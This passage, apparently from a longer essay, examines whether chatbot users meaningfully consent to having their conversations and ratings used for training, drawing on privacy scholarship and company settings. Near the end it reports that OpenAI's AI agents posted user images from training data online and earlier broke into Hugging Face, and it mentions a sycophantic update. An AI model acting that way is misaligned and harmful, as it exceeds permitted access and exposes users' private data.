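Anthropic describes its training on user conversations in two ways. It announced that it was giving users "the choice to allow their data to be used", which sounds like opt-in. But its contract, the *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), allows it to train on conversations "unless you opt out of training through your account settings". If users keep using Claude after Anthropic posts new terms, the contract also treats that as agreement to them. How far a company may change its terms this way depends on the country.

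### The settings in late 2026

ChatGPT's main control over training is a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone". On personal accounts it is on by default, including for subscribers to the paid Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Turning it off leaves the user's chat history intact. Separate controls cover voice mode and the extra material that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, takes from a programmer's working environment. Even if the user has turned the main switch off, OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work. OpenAI says this is to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse.

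Claude has a similar switch in its privacy settings, and Anthropic doesn't use "incognito" chats to improve the model even when the switch is on.

Gemini's control is a setting called Keep Activity. Google (2025) had it on by default for adults, under an earlier name, and let younger users opt in. When a user turns it off, Google stops saving new chats to their history and disconnects some linked apps, such as Google Workspace. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, objects that this forces people to choose between refusing to contribute and being able to return to an unfinished conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic let users keep their history while opting out of training, so the trade-off appears to be a design decision.

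Google also uses chats to create anonymised data for improving its services, and the Gemini settings don't control this. It uses transcripts from Gemini Live, the voice and video feature, to improve its services unless the user opts out, but it uses the recordings for this purpose only if the user turns on a separate setting.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting | "Improve the model for everyone" | Model training choice in Privacy Settings | Keep Activity |
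| Can users opt out and keep their chat history? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What can a rating release after an opt-out? | The entire conversation | The entire conversation | The last 24 hours of chats, with uploads |
| Which chats stay out of training? | Temporary chats | Incognito chats | Temporary chats |

Christakis compared these three with Grok and DeepSeek and found that all five train on consumers' chats by default.

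### A rating can override an opt-out

At Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, rating a conversation lets the company train on it even if the user has opted out. Anthropic's wording is the firmest. Even if users opt out, "we will use Materials for model training" when they give feedback, and "Materials" means both what the user typed and what Claude replied. Users also agree that Anthropic may use their feedback however it chooses. This exception to the opt-out appears in Anthropic's privacy policies from both before and after the revision of 8 July 2026, according to a comparison by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

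Anthropic makes a second exception for conversations that it flags for safety review. Its contract allows it to use these to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or advance its safety research. On its help page, Anthropic describes a narrower use, which includes training models for the team that enforces its rules. Irene can avoid the first exception by never rating anything, but she can't be sure of avoiding the second, because she doesn't decide what gets flagged. A company has a good reason not to let people opt out of safety monitoring, since those who intend harm would be the first to do so. That reason supports reviewing a dangerous conversation and training a filter on it, but gives much less support to using the conversation to teach Claude how to talk.

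Companies can defend the feedback exception too. A thumbs-down is nearly useless without the reply it refers to, and interpreting it usually requires the question as well. Giving feedback is also deliberate, and a specific act can reasonably override an earlier general refusal. If a patient has told a teaching hospital not to show her records to students but later asks a lecturer to show her X-ray to the class, he does nothing wrong by agreeing.

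Christakis reports that at least two providers let a single click on a rating button override a user's opt-out from training without warning the user, and proposes a "feedback-proof" opt-out that a rating could not override.

The exception for explicit feedback matters more for preference data than for other kinds of training data. A user's opt-out normally covers her implicit feedback, such as Irene's remark that the first answer ignored her tablets. But if she rates a reply, the company can use the rating and the rest of the conversation, including that remark. To be sure of keeping her judgements out of training, she has to avoid rating replies as well as opt out.

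### Businesses get a different default

Companies treat business customers differently from consumers. OpenAI doesn't train by default on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare, or on what developers send through its API. OpenAI explains that organisations can choose to share data, including feedback, through their own controls. Anthropic left its business, government and education products out of the 2025 change, but ratings are again an exception. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for training?*, the company may train on a conversation if someone using a commercial product clicks thumbs up or thumbs down.

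King and colleagues describe this as a two-tiered system in which businesses get by default the privacy that consumers have to ask for. Payment may explain part of the difference, since businesses pay and many consumers get a free service in return for their data. But it can't be the whole explanation, because people who pay for ChatGPT Plus or Claude Pro have the same default as people who pay nothing. Businesses also have trade secrets and duties to their own clients. Irene has secrets too, but businesses have lawyers to read and negotiate their contracts, so a supplier that trained on their documents by default would probably lose them as customers.

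The difference also affects whose preferences the companies collect. By default, a pharmacist using a business account at work contributes no preferences, while Irene, at home and annoyed at being sent to a pharmacist, contributes hers. Companies can correct for this by hiring experts to write and rank answers, but the conversations they collect without special arrangements come mostly from people using chatbots in their private lives.

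### What "improve" leaves out

OpenAI labels its training switch with the claim that training on users' content makes ChatGPT "better for you and everyone who uses it". King and colleagues regard this as guilt-shaming because it presents refusal as a failure to help other people. They didn't test how users react to the label, so the charge rests on their reading of it. OpenAI does at least disclose that the training affects other users, which a phrase such as "improve our services" would leave vague.

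Telling users that their conversations help improve a model doesn't explain what improvement consists of. On its help page, OpenAI mentions accuracy, solving the user's specific problems, general capabilities and safety. It adds that the data helps it understand "user needs and preferences", which comes close to describing preference training, but the benefit it gives is that the model becomes "more efficient over time". Google's description of its reviewers' work mentions only quality, accuracy and harm. Microsoft, in a passage that King and colleagues quote, argues that varied conversations help its models serve different regions, languages and cultures.

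Anthropic explains more than other companies about where a model's values come from. Its page on personal data in training describes a "constitution", a set of principles partly based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Anthropic uses to guide Claude's training and judge its outputs. On the same page, Anthropic promises to use people's data "solely to make Claude better for everyone". But it doesn't explain whether users' chats and ratings can affect how Claude applies those principles, such as how firmly it tells users to consult a pharmacist.

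The companies don't tell users in any of these explanations that their conversations may shape a model's values, such as how it weighs candour against comfort or caution against convenience. They might answer that they use chats mainly to teach skills and leave decisions about values to their written policies. If so, the omission would be accurate, and they could add a sentence saying this. But ratings aren't separated into those about skills and those about values. Irene's thumbs-down could teach a model to write shorter answers or to stop mentioning pharmacists, and she has no say in which.

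OpenAI's sycophantic update shows how broadly the word "improve" can apply. Under OpenAI's terms, users who left "Improve the model for everyone" switched on had also given permission for their data to be used in that update.

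## Do users understand and freely choose?

Users who leave a data-use setting on formally give the company permission, but privacy scholars have long argued that people who accept online terms rarely know what they are agreeing to, understand it or have a real chance to refuse. Most of the scholars' evidence comes from websites, shops and banks. Newer research on chatbot users supports some of their arguments better than others.

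### Why privacy scholars distrust notice-and-choice

American companies began posting privacy notices voluntarily in the late 1990s. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, supported the practice and acted against companies that broke the promises in their notices. In 1998 it told Congress that people could exercise choice "by simply clicking a box on the computer screen", as the legal scholar Daniel Solove recounts in *Murky Consent* (2024).

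Solove had already argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2012) that this approach asks people to do something they can't. It gives them some rights and leaves them to weigh the harms and benefits of every use of their data. But too many organisations collect data for anyone to deal with each one separately. Harm also tends to come from many small disclosures combined, and nobody can judge their combined effect while making one of them. Irene's question about her tablets reveals little by itself, but added to a year of chats about her job, her clinic and her daughter's divorce, it could identify her and reveal a good deal about her health.

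Richards and Hartzog (2019), in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, describe three ways consent goes wrong. It is unwitting when people don't know what they are agreeing to, coerced when they would lose too much by refusing, and incapacitated when they are unable to consent, as young children are. They still think consent works when companies ask rarely, when people can easily imagine the possible harm, and when people have a reason to take each request seriously.

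A request to train on chats meets the first of these conditions fairly well. Irene may see one when she signs up and another when the terms change, whereas cookie banners interrupt her every day, so fatigue is a weaker explanation for a careless click here than elsewhere on the web. But the harm is hard to imagine. She can more easily picture a stranger reading her messages than next year's model giving a slightly worse answer about tablets. She also has little reason to take the request seriously when it appears, because she opened the app to ask about something else.

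### Reading the terms and leaving the defaults

In 2008, Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that reading all the privacy policies relevant to one person would take about 201 hours a year, or 33 minutes a day. The average policy in their study was 2,514 words long. Solove cites a later count in which the policies of the 20 most-used apps averaged 3,964 words in 2018.

Few people try to understand the terms they accept. According to research that Solove reviews, only one or two in every thousand people shopping for software online opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it. Florencia Marotta-Wurgler found that making people click "I agree" beside the terms raised readership by only 1 percent.

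In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested whether people read the terms they accept online. They asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. About 74 percent skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick sign-up. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a document that should have taken about half an hour to read. About 98 percent of participants missed clauses in the terms of service about passing data to employers and the US National Security Agency, and about handing over a first-born child as payment.

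No court would enforce the clause about the child, and someone joining a free social network may reasonably assume that the terms can't hurt them much. But the experiment rules out one defence of click-through consent, that people who accept terms have at least glanced at the important parts.

People also tend to leave settings as they find them. In an experiment that Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse published in 2002, about 48 percent of participants agreed to hear about further health surveys when they had to tick a box to say yes. When they had to tick a box to say no, about 96 percent were counted as agreeing. The two groups presumably had similar preferences, so at least one of these figures must be a poor measure of them. Solove cites a survey in which only 0.5 percent of bank customers had opted out of data sharing, which could mean that few objected to it or that few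 knew about it. The number of users who leave a chatbot's training setting on is ambiguous in the same way.

The argument from reading time is weaker for chatbots than for the web as a whole. A policy of 2,514 words takes about ten minutes to read, and someone who talks to one chatbot every day could spare that once. But companies often spread their explanations of what they do with chats over several documents. Even if Irene read them all, she would learn how long the company could keep her chat, but not what her thumbs-down might train a model to do.

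### How much does a user need to understand?

In an experiment, Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton found that simplifying privacy notices had essentially no effect on what people understood, what they were willing to disclose or what protection they expected. In a study by Kirsten Martin, people who read a privacy notice still believed that their data had more protection than the notice promised. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 52 percent of respondents wrongly thought that having a privacy policy meant a company kept all its users' information confidential.

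Solove concludes that companies have no good way to write a notice, because a short one leaves out what matters and a long one is too much for readers. He adds that expertise doesn't solve the problem, since after more than 25 years of studying privacy he still can't tell whether he should use a smart doorbell. To decide properly, he would have to question the company's engineers, examine its algorithms and their training data, and check its security, then do the same for thousands of other organisations.

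Beauchamp and Faden hold that consent requires only substantial understanding. A patient can consent to an anaesthetic without knowing how it acts on nerve cells. Similarly, a user doesn't need to know how a reward model works, but does need to know that people may read the conversation, that the company may keep it for years, and that the user's reactions may change how a later model answers other people. A company could explain this in three sentences. The consequences are much harder to explain, because the company can't say, at any length, what a future model will learn from a particular user.

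### What chatbot users believed in 2023

In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 ChatGPT users in 2023 and had them draw what they thought happened to their messages. Eight believed that ChatGPT used their messages to judge whether its answers had satisfied them, and that it would learn to give more answers like the popular ones. Ten believed that their words could themselves become training material and influence what other people saw. The researchers couldn't get a clear answer from the remaining participant.

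The eight who saw their messages as feedback on quality had a rough idea of preference training, and Zhang and colleagues note that this view resembles RLHF. But it made it harder for some of them to see how a personal detail, such as a postcode, could turn up in a later answer. The ten who saw their messages as training material could more easily understand that risk, yet two of them thought the training affected only their own version of ChatGPT. Those two might have consented to improving a private assistant but not a public one.

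The researchers also asked about memorisation, in which a model repeats details from its training data. Only three participants had raised it themselves. When the researchers explained it to the other 16, most remained unconcerned, often because they felt they had shared nothing sensitive. Four were surprised and became more worried, and three of these said they might change what they shared. A company can't know in advance which users would react this way.

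Fourteen of the 19 participants didn't know that they could opt out of training. At the time, ChatGPT offered two ways to do it. A setting in the menu stopped training but also switched off chat history, so several participants hesitated or refused to use it. A separate form let people keep their history, but OpenAI had put the link in a help article, and no participant found it unaided. One participant who paid for the Plus plan was surprised that his subscription didn't exempt him from training.

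A study of 19 people can't show how common these beliefs were, and it describes an old version of ChatGPT. OpenAI has since separated training from chat history. Still, the interviews show that people can know a company trains on chats and be mistaken about something that would affect their decision. They also show how much the design of a setting can matter, since some of these users wanted to opt out but didn't because they would have lost their chat history.

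### Which safeguards matter to users?

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, tried to measure what makes a use of chats acceptable. They recruited 300 American ChatGPT users and gave each 30 short scenarios in which the participant's conversations had been shared with another organisation. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose, the subject of the chats and whether the participant was asked for consent. Participants rated each use from 0 to 100 on how appropriate it was and how much it would concern them.

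The table shows how some of these details changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks a difference that the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

| Change to the scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Collection without notice, instead of a request for consent | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| Notice of collection, instead of a request for consent | −0.4* | +0.2* |
| Personal details left in the chats | −2.0 | +2.3 |
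| No anonymisation | −1.4 | +1.1* |
| Training future AI models, instead of improving people's experience of AI | −0.4* | +0.5* |

The recipient made no detectable difference either, so participants were about as comfortable with a big technology company as with a hospital. Tran and colleagues conclude that people care more about procedures, such as consent and the removal of personal details, than about who receives the data.

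However, the procedures didn't change the ratings by much. The estimated appropriateness was about 41 out of 100 when a hospital received anonymised chats, with personal details removed and consent requested beforehand, compared with an average of 37.6 across all scenarios. Participants thus leaned towards disapproval even with every safeguard in place.

In the second row, telling people about the collection was about as acceptable as asking them, which could give a company some reassurance. But the scenarios that involved asking didn't say whether the participant had agreed, and participants may have rated asking lower because they could imagine refusing. The scenarios also concerned passing chats to another organisation, which some people may mind more than training by the company that runs the chatbot.

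The same participants were more relaxed about other uses. On a scale where 50 was neutral, their willingness to give chatbots access to their chat history in return for more personalised answers averaged 62.9, compared with 34.9 for their search history. Although 82 percent considered chatbot conversations sensitive, 47 percent had used ChatGPT for advice on health or wellness.

People's views differ widely and language models predict them poorly, so a company that wants to know whether a particular user would agree has to ask. In *PrivacySim*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) had nine language models predict the answers of 1,000 people from five studies, including this survey, using facts about each person. On the 100-point scale, a prediction within 15 points counted as correct. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Flash was right 37.1 percent of the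 time when given no facts about the person, and only 40.3 percent when given their experience with AI and their general attitude to privacy.

### A pop-up with the switch already on

In 2025 Anthropic asked users for permission to train on their conversations, using a pop-up with an "Accept" button and a training switch that was already on. This was reasonably good disclosure because users could read the request on a single screen and refuse it without searching through a menu. However, the pop-up left out how the training might change the models.

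Pressing "Accept" is poor evidence of understanding. Suppose 100 people see a pop-up with a training switch that is on by default. If asked plainly, 40 would agree to training and 60 would refuse, but half of each group overlook the switch and leave it on. Of the 50 who notice it, 20 leave it on and 30 turn it off. The company counts 70 people as having agreed, but only 20 of them made a decision. Of the other 50, 20 would have agreed if they had noticed the switch, and 30 would have refused.

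These numbers are made up, and perhaps very few people overlooked Anthropic's switch, but the company couldn't tell how many did from its count of acceptances. It could find out by showing some users separate yes and no buttons and comparing the results. Solove similarly complains that a website can easily record whether a visitor opened its privacy notice and how long she stayed on the page, but American law doesn't require anyone to check.

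The pop-up does better on voluntariness. A user who noticed the switch could turn it off and keep using Claude, so in Richards and Hartzog's terms her consent is more likely to be unwitting than coerced. Critics could still call the design manipulative. Solove places manipulation between persuasion and coercion, and cites a review which found that all definitions of it involve bypassing a person's rational decision-making. A switch that is already on fits that description if it keeps people opted in mainly because they miss it. If most people notice it and don't mind, it is only a nudge. Most of the definitions also require intent, and nothing Anthropic has published settles what its designers intended. But Anthropic could have avoided setting a default by leaving the switch unset until the user chose.

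A pop-up about training in general also can't establish consent to the exception for ratings. If a user turns off training and later presses thumbs-down, and the company doesn't remind her what data this releases, she consents unwittingly.

### What refusing costs

Refusal is a real option if a person can say no and still get what she came for. ChatGPT and Claude users can, but Gemini users who refuse have to give up saving their new chats. That loss is trivial for someone who asks about recipes, but it may be enough to stop someone from refusing if she is halfway through planning a house move with the chatbot's help.

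Where a company offers no way to opt out of training, people who object have to give up the service. Solove quotes the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argues that people may lose too much by staying out of social and commercial life for the choice to count as free. One of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed could not imagine doing his work or daily activities without ChatGPT, so he would have little choice but to accept training if the only alternative were to leave.

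A person with good alternatives has more freedom to refuse. If one chatbot doesn't let users opt out of training, Irene can switch to one that does and opt out there, provided that it works as well for her and she knows the option exists. Because all the leading companies train by default, she has to act to avoid contributing whichever of them she uses, but the default alone doesn't force her to contribute.

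Asking for data in return for a service is not always wrong. Solove accepts that some people gladly make that trade, and one of Zhang's interviewees called it "a fair game", which became the study's title. Such a trade can be fair if both sides know the terms. It is harder to justify for people who already pay with money, and for a 14-year-old, who can press a switch but may not be competent to decide.

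### The case for accepting the click

Defenders of click-through consent argue, with good reason, that skipping the terms can be sensible because reading them takes time and effort and seldom changes what a person does. The legal scholar Richard Epstein calls this "rational ignorance" and says he practises it himself. Solove agrees that people can rationally fail to manage their privacy, since the task never ends.

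This shows that Irene can responsibly use a chatbot without reading its terms, but not that she agreed to whatever they contain. People buy food without reading about its production because they expect someone to have made sure it's safe. Similarly, a person who skips the terms can be said to accept what she would expect to find there. In 2026, after years of press coverage, that may include training on chats, but it almost certainly doesn't include training on a whole conversation because she rated one reply after opting out.

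A visible switch is much better than a clause buried in a long policy. It gives people who care a quick way to act, and Tran and colleagues found that participants minded collection more when nobody had told them about it. Solove worries that stronger forms of consent can backfire, because a company that has recorded a user's click may feel entitled to do more with the data. He offers this as a prediction and cites no study of companies that behaved that way. Even if he is right, the remedy would be to limit what the click permits rather than to hide the switch again.

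Many users may not mind. Zhang's team found that many participants were happy to contribute data to improve the system. If most people feel this way, training on chats upsets fewer people than the critics imply, and a company might have grounds for doing it that don't depend on consent. But one person's willingness can't authorise the use of another person's conversation. In the invented example, the 20 people who would have agreed lose little when the company treats them as having done so, but the 30 who would have refused still have a complaint.

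People can care about privacy and still tell a chatbot about their blood pressure. Richards and Hartzog reject the accusation that such behaviour is hypocritical, since companies can steer people into acting against their own interests. People may also disclose things simply because they need help. Irene told the chatbot about her tablets because she wanted help with her dizziness, and she could want that help and still object to what happens to the conversation afterwards.

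The most practical defence comes from contract law, which has long accepted agreement without reading. Brian Bix, a legal scholar whom Solove discusses, concedes that real consent is missing from most modern contracts but thinks courts should still enforce them. Trade would suffer if people could escape their agreements by proving they hadn't read them. That is a good reason to hold Irene to the price of a subscription she signed up for, but the need for predictable commerce doesn't establish whether she authorised anyone to use her conversation. American courts haven't even agreed on whether a privacy policy is a contract. Companies also keep the right to rewrite their terms, as all 122 leading websites in one study did, so a user who accepts them may be agreeing to terms that haven't been written yet.

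Abolishing consent would create its own problem, because the state would have to decide for people who are happy to share their chats. Asking for consent more often also burdens people, and Corren, a legal scholar at Berkeley, argues that regulators should count that burden just as they count the burden that regulation places on firms.

Solove would keep the click as a form of consent but have it permit much less. He calls this "murky consent", a weak licence that lapses if the company manipulates people, defies their reasonable expectations, puts its own interests before theirs or exposes them to unreasonable risk. For example, if people wouldn't reasonably expect a company to train AI on their data, adding a sentence to the privacy notice would not be enough, whether the company used opt-in or opt-out. On this view, Irene's click might let a company use her thumbs-down to find out that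 an answer was unclear, but it would not let the company treat her complaint as a reason to disregard her opt-out.

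## Can anyone consent to effects they cannot foresee or undo?

Suppose Irene reads and understands everything the company has published about training, then deliberately leaves on the setting that lets it train on her conversations. Most of the usual complaints about click-through consent no longer apply to her. But neither she nor the company knows how her conversations will change a model. They may also describe people whose permission she never asked for, and if she regrets her decision next year, she can't remove the conversations' effect from a model already trained on them.

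### Agreeing to something nobody can describe

The company could tell Irene which kind of training it does, but predicting what a model will learn from her chats is much harder. When Meta's researchers rewarded a chatbot for the hearts users gave it, it began saying goodbye too often, and nobody who sent a heart could have agreed to that beforehand. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, regard this as a general problem with large collections of data. Much of the data's value lies in uses nobody has thought of yet, so no company can give notice of them.

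A company could ask for specific consent, for instance to use one conversation to train its next model to answer questions about medicines. In practice, companies ask for open-ended consent, which covers whatever a user types and whatever "improving" the models turns out to involve. (US research rules have a related category called broad consent, with conditions of its own.)

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003) that wholly specific consent is an illusion. People consent to an action under some description, and every description leaves something out. A patient can agree to have her appendix removed without agreeing to each cut and stitch. Her agreement also doesn't carry over from one description to another, even if both are true of the same act. Irene might agree to "improve answers about medicines" and object to "make the chatbot mention pharmacists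 less", although a single training run could do both.

Neil Manson and O'Neill developed this into a theory in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). They treat consent as a waiver. Ordinary rules forbid people to cut each other open or read each other's letters, and someone who consents sets aside one of these rules for a particular purpose while the others stay in force. She needs to understand which rule she is setting aside. On this view, Irene can let the company's reviewers read her question about dizziness without knowing what any model will learn from it, but her consent to that doesn't allow them to publish it.

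Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, in *Preface to a Theory of Consent Transactions* (2010), put more weight on whether the two sides treat each other fairly. On this view, a person's consent can be good enough even if she understands less than Beauchamp and Faden would require. For example, someone who buys an old car doesn't know how long it will run. The sale can be fair if the seller doesn't know either, but not if the seller knows the brakes are failing and doesn't say so.

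An AI company shares much of Irene's ignorance about the next model, but it knows how heavily it weighs users' ratings and what went wrong the last time it relied on them, as OpenAI does after its sycophantic update. A fair request for consent would disclose such facts. The comparison with buying a car is also flawed, because the buyer is the one stranded when the engine fails. If ratings make a chatbot careless about medicines, much of the harm falls on people like Tomas, who had no part in the agreement.

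The effects worth worrying about come from all users' conversations combined, and the company asks every user for the same open-ended permission. A company could object that this concern exaggerates the importance of one conversation, which is a few hundred tokens among trillions. That is a good reason for Irene not to worry about her chat about dizziness, but it doesn't address the combined effects.

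O'Neill's defence of incomplete information also requires that people be able to ask for more detail and withdraw consent they have already given. Being able to withdraw makes open-ended consent easier to accept.

### The people Irene talks about

Suppose Irene also asks the chatbot how to help her daughter through a divorce. To get useful advice, she describes her daughter's debts and her son-in-law's drinking. Irene can waive her own claim to privacy but not theirs. Her son-in-law may have no account with the company, in which case he can't opt out of training or delete the conversation. He probably doesn't know the conversation took place. An employee is in the same position when a manager pastes their appraisal into a chatbot to soften the wording.

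Users shouldn't need consent from everyone they mention. People have always discussed their relatives with friends and doctors, often for the relatives' own good, and requiring Irene to ask her son-in-law first would mainly stop her from getting help. But she would expect a friend to keep the story private. Nissenbaum has argued elsewhere that the norms of the setting where people share information continue to apply to it, so a doctor may pass a patient's details to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. By that standard, Irene does nothing wrong by asking for advice, but the company needs further justification to keep the story and train on it, and her permission alone isn't enough.

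Removing names helps, but less so for an unusual story, which the neighbours could still recognise. The company can deal with this better than Irene can. Before training, it could drop passages about other people, or keep her question and replace the family with an invented one.

### When other people's consent is enough

Refusing to take part doesn't protect people from what a company learns from those who agree. Barocas and Nissenbaum give the example of Target, an American retailer that wanted to know which of its customers were pregnant. Its analysts studied what the small number of women on its baby-shower registry bought, then searched for the same pattern in other customers' records. Target could therefore list a woman as probably pregnant even if she had told it nothing. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few people who disclose something expose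 everyone who resembles them. As the group that discloses becomes more representative, each further refusal makes less difference.

The trouble with this argument is that most knowledge about people comes from studying other people. Doctors learned that smoking causes lung cancer by studying some smokers, and applied the finding to smokers who had never joined a study. Nobody thinks those other smokers should have had a veto over the research. If Target wrongs a customer, it does so by acting on a guess about something she had kept private. A rule against acting on such guesses would protect her better than a rule about whose receipts the analysts may examine.

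Barocas and Nissenbaum could accept most of this. They say consent still has a role but complain that it has become the only safeguard, so that almost any practice becomes permissible once someone agrees to it. They would rather people judged the purposes of data use directly. "Tyranny" is too strong a word for what the willing customers did, but the point about refusal still holds despite the objection.

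Preference training makes refusal less effective in another way. The company gives Tomas the kind of answer that other people liked, without having to infer anything about him, and he may make that answer worse for himself by opting out.

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot, of whom 600 prefer brief medical answers and 400 prefer cautious ones that mention a pharmacist. People who prefer cautious answers may also be more careful with their data, so say that half of them opt out of training, compared with a tenth of the others. The company then learns from 540 people who prefer brevity and 200 who prefer caution. Brevity has 73 percent support in this data, compared with 60 percent among all users. If each person compares the two kinds of answer once, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the gap between the answers' scores at about 1.0 instead of 0.4. By keeping their chats out of training, the 200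 cautious people who opted out helped make the chatbot less cautious.

These numbers are invented, and people's taste in medical advice may be unrelated to their use of privacy settings. Even so, with a single switch, people have to give up their say in training to keep their conversations private, and some would want to make these choices separately.

### Adam's tattoo and Ben's arrest

Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, thinks privacy law focuses on the wrong relationship. It mostly deals with what she calls the vertical relation, between a person and the company that collects their data. She is more interested in the horizontal relation, between that person and everyone else whom the data helps someone classify or influence.

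In her main example, a former gang member called Adam uploads photographs of his tattoos to a site for enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. A company that makes tattoo-recognition software buys the site and trains its software on the pictures, and the police use the results to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam shared his pictures willingly and approves of how the police used them. Giving Adam stronger rights over his data would not help Ben, and it makes no difference to Ben whether the picture came from Adam or someone else with that tattoo.

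Irene is in roughly Adam's position, and Tomas is in roughly Ben's. The connection between Irene and Tomas is even looser, because the software picks Ben out by a feature he shares with Adam, while a change in a chatbot's manner can affect anyone who asks it a question.

Viljoen argues that companies that collect data want these effects on other people, because one person's data is nearly worthless to them until they can use it to learn about others. She therefore rejects the comparison to pollution, a by-product that a factory owner would gladly eliminate. She concludes that public, democratic institutions should weigh the interests of everyone affected. Ari Waldman, reviewing an earlier draft for Jotwell, added that users become "unwitting accomplices" in shaping other people's behaviour, though that seems a harsh description of someone who only wanted to know why she was dizzy.

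The theory's main difficulty is that horizontal relations are everywhere, even on a recipe site that promotes its most popular dishes. Viljoen separates the serious cases from the trivial ones by asking whether the data helps to sustain inequality. Data about early pregnancy is sensitive partly because people have used pregnancy to oppress women, while "redheads who like cats" have no such history. This explains Ben's case well but not Tomas's. People who take blood-pressure tablets aren't an oppressed group, and a chatbot that became vaguer about medicines could harm patients of every kind. Viljoen's more general claim, that a population should have some say in the use of data that affects all of it, fits Tomas's case better.

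Giving the population a say creates a problem for anyone who wants to refuse. Viljoen accepts that a legitimate public body might make some data collection compulsory, for example to provide clean water or healthcare fairly. Someone who objects to a company training on her chats may object just as much to a ministry doing it. Viljoen would keep some individual rights, including a right against being identified from aggregate data, and admits that people's interests can conflict. Restricting the collection of pregnancy data may protect one woman but frustrate another who wants to use a fertility app. So Viljoen's theory doesn't make Irene's consent redundant.

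She also identifies a weakness in data trusts, in which people pool their rights and a trustee bargains for them. The trusts usually represent only the people who supply the data. A trust for chatbot users might get Irene better terms, but it would not represent Tomas if he had contributed no data.

### What the off switch leaves in place

By the time Irene changes her mind, her conversation may be in a training dataset, and a model may have been trained on it. Deleting the chat removes it from her history and can keep it out of future datasets, but it doesn't change the trained model. When Anthropic changed its terms in 2025, it told users that if they later turned training off, their data would remain in training that had already started and in models it had already trained.

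Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, rather than storing each conversation in a separate file. Each adjustment starts from the result of the one before. Consider a toy model with a single weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each user's preferred value. Irene's value is 10, so she moves the weight up by 5. The next user's value is 4, which brings it down to 4.5. Without Irene, the second user would have moved it from 0 to 2. Subtracting Irene's 5 from the final 4.5 gives −0.5 rather than 2, because her adjustment also changed the size and direction of the next one.

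Training adjusts a large chatbot's billions of weights many times, so Irene's thumbs-down is hard to trace. It is even harder if the thumbs-down reached the chatbot through a reward model.

### How much of a conversation can a model repeat?

Models sometimes reproduce their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined 1,800 pieces of text generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that about 600 contained passages the model had memorised. Some included names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some had appeared in only one training document. Two years later, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually stopped and sometimes produced training text instead. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages with about $200 worth of queries.

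Those experiments mainly concerned text from the web. The most relevant evidence on preference data comes from *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (2024), in which Aneesh Pappu and colleagues tested models that complete computer code. The models were much less likely to memorise examples used for the reward model and reinforcement learning than examples used directly for fine-tuning. One would expect this, since a reward model passes on scores, not text. But most of what a model had memorised during fine-tuning remained after RLHF, and a method that trained directly on preference pairs carried a higher risk of memorisation than RLHF did.

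If the company uses only Irene's thumbs-down, a model is unlikely to repeat her words to a stranger. Fine-tuning on the whole conversation is riskier, and she can't tell which the company does.

### The images that OpenAI's agents posted

Training data can also leak without any model memorising it. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had put images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that the company had identified 53 instances and that the links were not publicly listed.

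The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report, attributes the agents' access to the images to OpenAI's use of anonymised user data in part of its training. Oreskovic (2026) likewise writes in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* that the agents apparently found the images in the company's training data. Both accounts describe agents obtaining stored files, not a model recreating pictures it had memorised.

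OpenAI declined to tell Reuters when the agents had posted the images or whether the images identified real people. Most reports give the total as 53 images, but The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) notes that the figure might mean 53 users, each with several uploads. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that the leak happened before OpenAI introduced the safeguards that followed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Oreskovic could not tell whether the two incidents were connected. Hosting companies had removed most of the images by the time OpenAI disclosed the leak.

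Mills writes that the users had not opted out of training, while The Brussels Times, relaying OpenAI's account, says they agreed to it. Because the training switch is on by default, both descriptions could fit a person who had never seen it. Neither would excuse the leak, which OpenAI called "not an appropriate use of this data". In Manson and O'Neill's terms, even a user who had knowingly waived the rule against training on her pictures hadn't waived the rule against posting them online.

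The leak also shows how anonymisation can make a mistake harder to undo. Constantin explains that before training, OpenAI removes account details and filters out names, contact details and account numbers. The company says it can't link the images back to accounts. It therefore can't identify the people affected or warn them directly, according to Begeek's *Des images d’utilisateurs d’OpenAI publiées sans autorisation* (2026). Removing the link makes it harder for a stranger to find out whose picture it is, but it also stops the owner from getting it back. Even so, three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the data might still contain identifying details.

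### Making a model forget

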